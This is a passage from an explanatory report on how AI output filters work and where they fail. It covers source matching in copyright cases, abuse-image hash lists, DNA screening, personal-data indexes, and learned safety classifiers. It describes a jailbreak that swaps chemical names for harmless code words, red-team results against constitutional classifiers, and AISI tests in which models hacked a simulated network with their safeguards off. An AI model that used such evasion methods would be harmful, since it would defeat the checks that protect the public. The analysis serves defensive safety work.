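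The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if it had. He therefore treated the filter as part of an undisputed description of the service, and nobody had to prove how well it worked. Researchers later extracted long passages of books from commercial models despite their safeguards, so other plaintiffs may well dispute that description.

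Alsup also ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A filter on Claude's answers was no defence to that claim, because the copying took place before the model wrote anything.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, which another judge in the same district decided two days after Alsup's ruling, included evidence of what models produced rather than what precautions their developer took. Experts prompted Meta's Llama models in ways meant to draw out memorized text and got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. However, these tests concerned the models themselves and covered only those books. A Llama model has since reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

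In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics. The two sides agreed in January 2025, with the court's approval, that Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers found the safeguards failing, they could notify Anthropic, which then had to investigate. This arrangement addresses both care and effectiveness, because outsiders can report misses that aren't in the company's logs. It doesn't produce a miss rate, since the publishers can report only the failures they find.

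The dispute continued after the agreement. The publishers have asked the court to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 works by copying lyrics in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). They also have a DMCA claim, and Anthropic cited the GitHub ruling against that claim the day after the Ninth Circuit published the ruling.

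At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing late that month, she complained that she couldn't get a clear answer about which categories of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A filter's record will be hard to assess until the parties settle those categories, because a check for exact lyrics probably wouldn't catch a mash-up.

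### Who makes the copy

Whether care or effectiveness matters more may depend on who the law treats as the copier. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement unless it engaged in conscious, culpable conduct (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). GitHub's *Developer policy update* describes the standard as requiring evidence of intent to encourage or materially contribute to infringement.

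A filter is useful evidence under that standard even if it misses many copies, because a company that tries to block copying is less likely to be encouraging it. But *Cox* concerned an internet provider whose customers shared music, so it doesn't settle who makes the copy when a model writes out a song.

In the lyrics case, Anthropic argues that its users, not the company, perform the deliberate act behind any lyrics Claude produces. If Lee accepts this, Anthropic's intentions will probably matter more than its filter's miss rate. If she treats Claude's outputs as Anthropic's own copying, good intentions will help much less, because US law doesn't require intent for direct infringement. Each set of lyrics the filter missed could then be a separate infringement, unless it was fair use.

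### When the model itself is a copy

An output filter can't remove a copy of a work stored inside the model. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI over nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's parameters contained the memorized lyrics, which was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the exception for text and data mining covered this memorization.

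The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. A filter that reliably blocked the lyrics could prevent this second infringement, but the first would continue because the lyrics would remain in the model's parameters. To end the first infringement, OpenAI would have to change the model or obtain a license. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, so it did not settle the question for Germany.

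A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" under UK law because it did not store the photographs used to train it. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, since the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce lyrics. The London judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

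Blocking did affect Getty's claim about the model's outputs. Getty dropped that claim during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty much of what it would have got from an injunction. Refusing particular prompts is much easier than recognising every infringing image. The court never had to decide how well the block worked.

Alsup did not decide whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, the question on which the Munich and London courts disagreed. He assumed for the sake of argument that Claude's models retained compressed copies of the books, and still found that the training was fair use. A developer with the same model and the same filter could therefore win in California and lose in Munich.

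### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused.

Under one measure in the copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warning users about them in the documentation. Another measure requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

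The commitment on safeguards applies whether a developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. A filter in the developer's own chatbot doesn't check the outputs of products that other companies build on the same model, so the developer may also need to reduce memorization during training or supply the filter with the model.

The code doesn't specify a type of filter, a match threshold, a maximum miss rate or a standard test. "Appropriate and proportionate" is mainly a standard of care, so a developer could document sensible precautions without knowing what share of copies they stop. A regulator who wanted evidence of effectiveness would have to ask for a measured miss rate.

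The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the code, so a developer that didn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing doesn't prove compliance, and it doesn't protect a developer from copyright lawsuits, so OpenAI could keep every commitment in the code and still lose the lawsuit brought by GEMA.

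### Indemnities that depend on the filter

Several AI vendors promise to cover a business customer's legal costs and damages if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. These promises, called indemnities, have conditions about filters. The wording changes often, and the version in the customer's own contract is the one that applies.

Under GitHub's 2023 terms for Copilot, the company would not defend a customer who had failed to set the filter for matching code to "Block". Microsoft's copyright commitment for Azure OpenAI was more flexible. Customers generating code had to turn on Microsoft's check for protected code, but they could choose to label matches instead of blocking them. Customers who chose labels had to comply with the license shown for any flagged code they used.

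OpenAI's indemnity for business customers excluded cases where the customer had disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters, citations or safety features. It also excluded outputs the customer had modified or combined with other products, and outputs the customer knew or should have known were likely to infringe. Google's cloud terms had a similar exclusion for customers who ignored or turned off filters and source citations.

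The table shows how terms like these would probably divide responsibility if a copyright owner sued.

| What happened | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The filter was on but missed a renamed copy, which the customer used unchanged | Vendor |
| The customer had switched the filter off | Customer |
| The filter labelled a match with its license, and the customer ignored the terms | Customer |
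| The customer rewrote the output, and the claim concerns the rewritten version | Customer, under terms like OpenAI's |
| An agent delivered a match despite the "Block" setting and recorded it in a log that nobody read | Unclear |

In the last case, the customer has met a condition that depends only on the setting. But the vendor could argue that the customer should have known about the match because the log recorded it. Copilot's agents can create this situation, so a company that uses them would be wise to ask the vendor in writing how the indemnity applies.

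Under these terms, the vendor pays when the filter misses copied code, and the customer has to keep the filter on and respond to what it finds. The vendor therefore has a financial reason to improve the filter's recall. But a generous indemnity doesn't show that recall is high, because a vendor can also afford one if copyright owners rarely sue or rarely discover the copying. The indemnity also covers only the customer's costs. The owner of a copied function may never learn of the copying, and a customer who loses in court may still have to remove the code from its product.

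## Does source matching work against harms other than copying?

Source matching works well against other harms when the harmful item is already on a list and reappears nearly unchanged, but it fails when the item is new. Online platforms use it to find known child abuse images, and companies that make DNA to order use it to look for dangerous sequences.

### Known child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, maintains one of the main lists. Its assessors decide whether each image or video is criminal and grade its severity, then their software computes a hash. Platforms receive only the hashes, so they can check uploads without storing or viewing illegal material. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year.

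The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a platform that pools hashes from its own staff, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Technology companies can use it for free, according to Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*.

Changing one pixel gives an image a completely new ordinary hash, as the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which describe roughly what an image looks like. In a simplified version, the software shrinks the image to a small grid, measures the brightness of each cell and writes 1 for every cell that is brighter than average:

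```
brightness          hash
200  190   60       1 1 0
180  150   50       1 1 0
 90   40   30       0 0 0
```

The average here is 110. Brightening the whole image by 20 raises the average to 130 but leaves the hash unchanged. The software compares two images by counting the positions where their hashes differ, and the operator chooses how many differences still count as a match.

Suppose the image shows a house with sunlight on its left side. A second photograph, taken from behind the house, might have the light on the right and produce the rows 011, 011 and 000. This hash differs from the first in four of nine positions, so the two photographs wouldn't match under a strict threshold. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains in *Perceptual hashing technology* that real systems also measure how similar two images are, regardless of what they depict, so very different pictures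 of the same thing don't match.

### How accurate the lists and the matching are

The best published evidence on accuracy concerns the lists. NCMEC hired Concentrix, a content moderation company, to audit all 538,922 images and videos on its own list (Concentrix, 2024). Moderators reviewed each item twice against the definition in US federal law. They found 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime that fell outside it, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

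The audit is strong evidence that the hashes on the list come from illegal material. It didn't test how often an innocent image's hash is close enough to an entry to match by accident, or how often an altered copy goes undetected.

There is much less public evidence on those two questions. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a 2019 test of Facebook's hashing software, described perceptual hashes as highly suitable for finding lightly altered material. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, one of the most widely used systems, is supposed to tolerate cropping, resizing and colour changes, according to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. But McKeown and Buchanan (2023), who tested several perceptual hashes on about a million images, noted that there had been little public evaluation, particularly on altered files. Platforms have relied on the technology for years, although less data has been published on its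 miss rate than on that of license scanners.

A list also protects only the services that check it. In 2025, 54 of the IWF's member organisations subscribed to its hash lists. Companies that use different kinds of video hash can't match each other's entries directly, as the Tech Coalition describes in *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. Apple developed its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, but dropped its plans to use it after critics objected, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. British rules have since made hash matching compulsory for some services, and the regulator, Ofcom, announced stronger measures in November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*.

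### Why newly generated images have no entry

An image gets onto the list only after someone finds it and an assessor grades it, so an image that an AI model has just generated won't be there. Even if it shows a real victim whose older images are all on the list, a perceptual hash won't match it to those images because it is a different picture. The IWF's analysts often see new AI-generated images of well-known victims.

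The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counted 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the criminal images it recorded. The number of AI-generated videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, or about 5% of the criminal videos, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. These figures cover only what the analysts found and recognised as AI-generated. The true share could be higher, because the analysts say many such images now look like ordinary photographs, with poor lighting and grain.

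Once the IWF has graded a realistic AI-generated image, it adds the image's hash to the same list it uses for photographs, so platforms can stop people from sharing the image again. Hash matching is much less useful for checking each output of an image generator, because it would catch only outputs that closely reproduce a listed picture.

To detect new material, platforms need a classifier, which is software that estimates what an image shows. Google offers partners CSAI Match, which looks for known videos, and the Content Safety API, a classifier.

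### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies first use software to compare the order with known sequences of concern, such as those of dangerous toxins and pathogens. The software's developers maintain the databases of these sequences. The check happens before the DNA is made, so it works the same way whether a person or an AI model produced the design.

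AI tools for designing proteins exposed a weakness in this method. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used such tools to redesign known proteins of concern (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). They tested four commercial screening systems on more than 75,000 variants, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands passed undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the work.

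The researchers then worked with the companies to update the software and its databases. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. All of the variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many of the proteins would work. The 3% miss rate may therefore overstate how often the tools would miss a functioning protein.

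This result is more encouraging than the record on rewritten software. The patches show that developers can widen a comparison to cover altered versions of known items, if someone runs the test and shares the failures before an attacker exploits them. But the variants all descended from proteins the researchers already knew to be dangerous, and the software would have no entry to match against a dangerous protein unlike any known one. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert described predicting future synthetic proteins of concern as a significant challenge still ahead.

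### Personal data and secrets

A model can reveal a phone number or password that it memorized in training or read in a document during its current task. Source matching can catch this only if the operator has an index of the information it wants to protect. For example, a bank that wants to stop its assistant from revealing customers' phone numbers has to give the filter a list of those numbers, and anyone who steals the list gets the numbers.

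Hashing protects some kinds of entry much better than others. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second can hash all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds and see which ones are in the index. A random 128-bit access key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try them all. An operator can therefore store plain hashes of long random keys fairly safely. For phone numbers, it needs a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret value that the operator stores somewhere else. Someone who steals the index but not the secret can't test guesses against it.

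A Bloom filter's false positives give a little protection. If the filter holds a million customers' numbers and has a false-positive rate of 1%, a thief who tests all 10 billion possibilities gets the million real numbers mixed with about 100 million false ones. Someone checking one particular number still learns a great deal, because a number that isn't in the filter has only a 1% chance of matching.

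The filter's behaviour can also leak data without any theft. A user could ask the assistant to repeat a phone number and see whether the system blocks the answer. If it does, the number probably belongs to a customer. One solution is to block everything that looks like a phone number, except for a short list of public numbers such as the bank's helpline. The index then holds only numbers the bank wants people to know.

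Recognising a format is often easier than keeping an index. Many online services begin their access keys with a fixed prefix, so a scanner can spot a leaked key that nobody has listed. Payment card numbers end in a check digit computed from the others, and nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers fail that test. But a format check can't tell a real card number from an invented one that passes, or recognise a password made of ordinary words.

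Exact matching suits this kind of data better than it suits prose or code. A near-copy of an article can pass exact matching and still contain most of the article, but a password with one wrong character doesn't work. Normalization turns `020 7946 0018` and `(020) 7946-0018` into the same string, though a number spelled out in words would need another rule.

The filter misses personal information with no fixed form. "She lives above the bakery on Mill Lane" can reveal someone's address without containing any string from a customer database. The filter also can't block a number that a customer has asked the bank to erase, unless the bank keeps some record of it for that purpose.

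Organisations also can't pool these indexes the way child-protection groups pool hashes, because a bank that shared its index would let other companies check whether someone is its customer.

| Use | What the index holds | Who maintains it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | Hashes of images and videos that people have graded | Charities and hotlines such as the IWF and NCMEC | New images, and copies altered beyond the threshold |
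| DNA orders | Known sequences of concern | Developers of screening software | Some redesigned variants, and dangers unlike any known one |
| Personal data and secrets | Protected or hashed records | Each organisation, for its own data | Unlisted records, and facts restated in other words |

### Harmful output with no source

In all three uses, somebody has to identify the harmful or private item before a filter can look for it. But AI models can now do harmful work that nobody has done before. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network, which it built with stronger security than its earlier tests and without planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run.

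Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will agree to do.

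A source check would help little against such an attack. An index of known hacking tools might flag any that the models reused, but security staff use many of the same tools to test their own networks. A tool that the models wrote for this network would not be in the index. Investigators could add it only after its first use, which might prevent a second.

As with copied code, better matching can't make up for missing entries. If a share *s* of harmful outputs have a source in the index, and the check catches a share *r* of those, its recall across all harmful outputs is

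recall = s × r

If 40% of harmful outputs copy a known source (*s*) and the matcher catches 95% of those copies (*r*), recall across all harmful outputs is 38%. Perfect matching would raise it only to 40%. Original attacks have no known source, so *s* is zero and recall is zero at any match threshold.

### Classifiers that judge what an output means

A learned classifier doesn't need a source. Developers train it on labelled examples until it can estimate how likely a new text is to belong to a category, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. For Anthropic's "constitutional" classifiers, language models generate large numbers of training examples from a written policy on what the classifier should and shouldn't allow. HaloGuard 1.0, an open classifier released in July 2026, also starts from a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes pairing harmful examples with harmless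 ones close to the boundary. The finished classifier returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, along with the most likely policy category.

The first version of Anthropic's system flagged many legitimate questions in technical subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

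The newer system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

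final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The researchers didn't separate correct flags from mistaken ones, but even if every flag had been a mistake, only 500 exchanges in a million would have been wrongly flagged.

Researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system to look for misses. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

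| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on prompt and output | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and output together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

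The 3.5% is a share of the earlier safeguard's cost. The first published version added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the earlier safeguard in the table also added 23%, the new system would add about 0.8%.

The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for fewer misses. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions, while four attacks on the earlier design did, which counts in the final system's favour.

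Cunningham and colleagues tested questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so none of these figures is a miss rate for cyberattacks. For cyber misuse, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those refusals come from the models themselves, so a separate check would have to catch any harmful answers Astra gave to the other 8.5%.

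A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access. It could still run a separate classifier or a source check.

### When both methods miss the same output

Source checks and classifiers look for different things, so many outputs that one misses are easy for the other.

| Output | Source check | Learned classifier |
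|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a licensed function | Catches it if the source is in the index | Misses it, because the code does nothing harmful |
| Known abuse image of an older teenager | Catches it if it is on the list | May be unable to judge the person's age |
| New weapon instructions of a kind the policy covers | Misses them | Usually catches them |
| Harmful answer in a code that the user set up in the prompt | Misses it | Often misses it if it reads only the output |
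| New kind of harm that the policy doesn't mention | Misses it | Probably misses it |

A list can reflect information that a classifier can't get from the image, as with the teenager in the second row. IWF analysts often can't tell from an image alone whether someone is 17 or 18. Police records of identified victims can settle the question, and every platform that uses the list can then apply that decision by matching the hash.

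Attackers have exploited the weakness in the fourth row, for example by telling the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, such as food flavourings. A classifier given only the answer could not identify what the words stood for, so Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads the prompt and the answer together. A source check would also miss the answer because the substitutions break up any matching text.

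Adding a source check to a classifier helps most when the two miss different outputs. Suppose the source check misses 10% of harmful outputs that have an indexed source, and the classifier misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If the source check also misses everything the classifier misses, 5% get past both, the same as with the classifier alone. The source check can't catch outputs with no indexed source, so the combined miss rate for those is always the classifier's own.

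Cunningham and colleagues measured this kind of overlap between their classifiers. Two separate classifiers gave more similar scores than the probe and a separate classifier did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers had trained all of them on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably came from the evidence each one used. A source check uses another kind of evidence, which should help with ordinary copies. It helps with coded answers only if the system can decode them first. A classifier that has read the prompt could flag the exchange, and the operator could then have a model restore the original words and run the source check on them.
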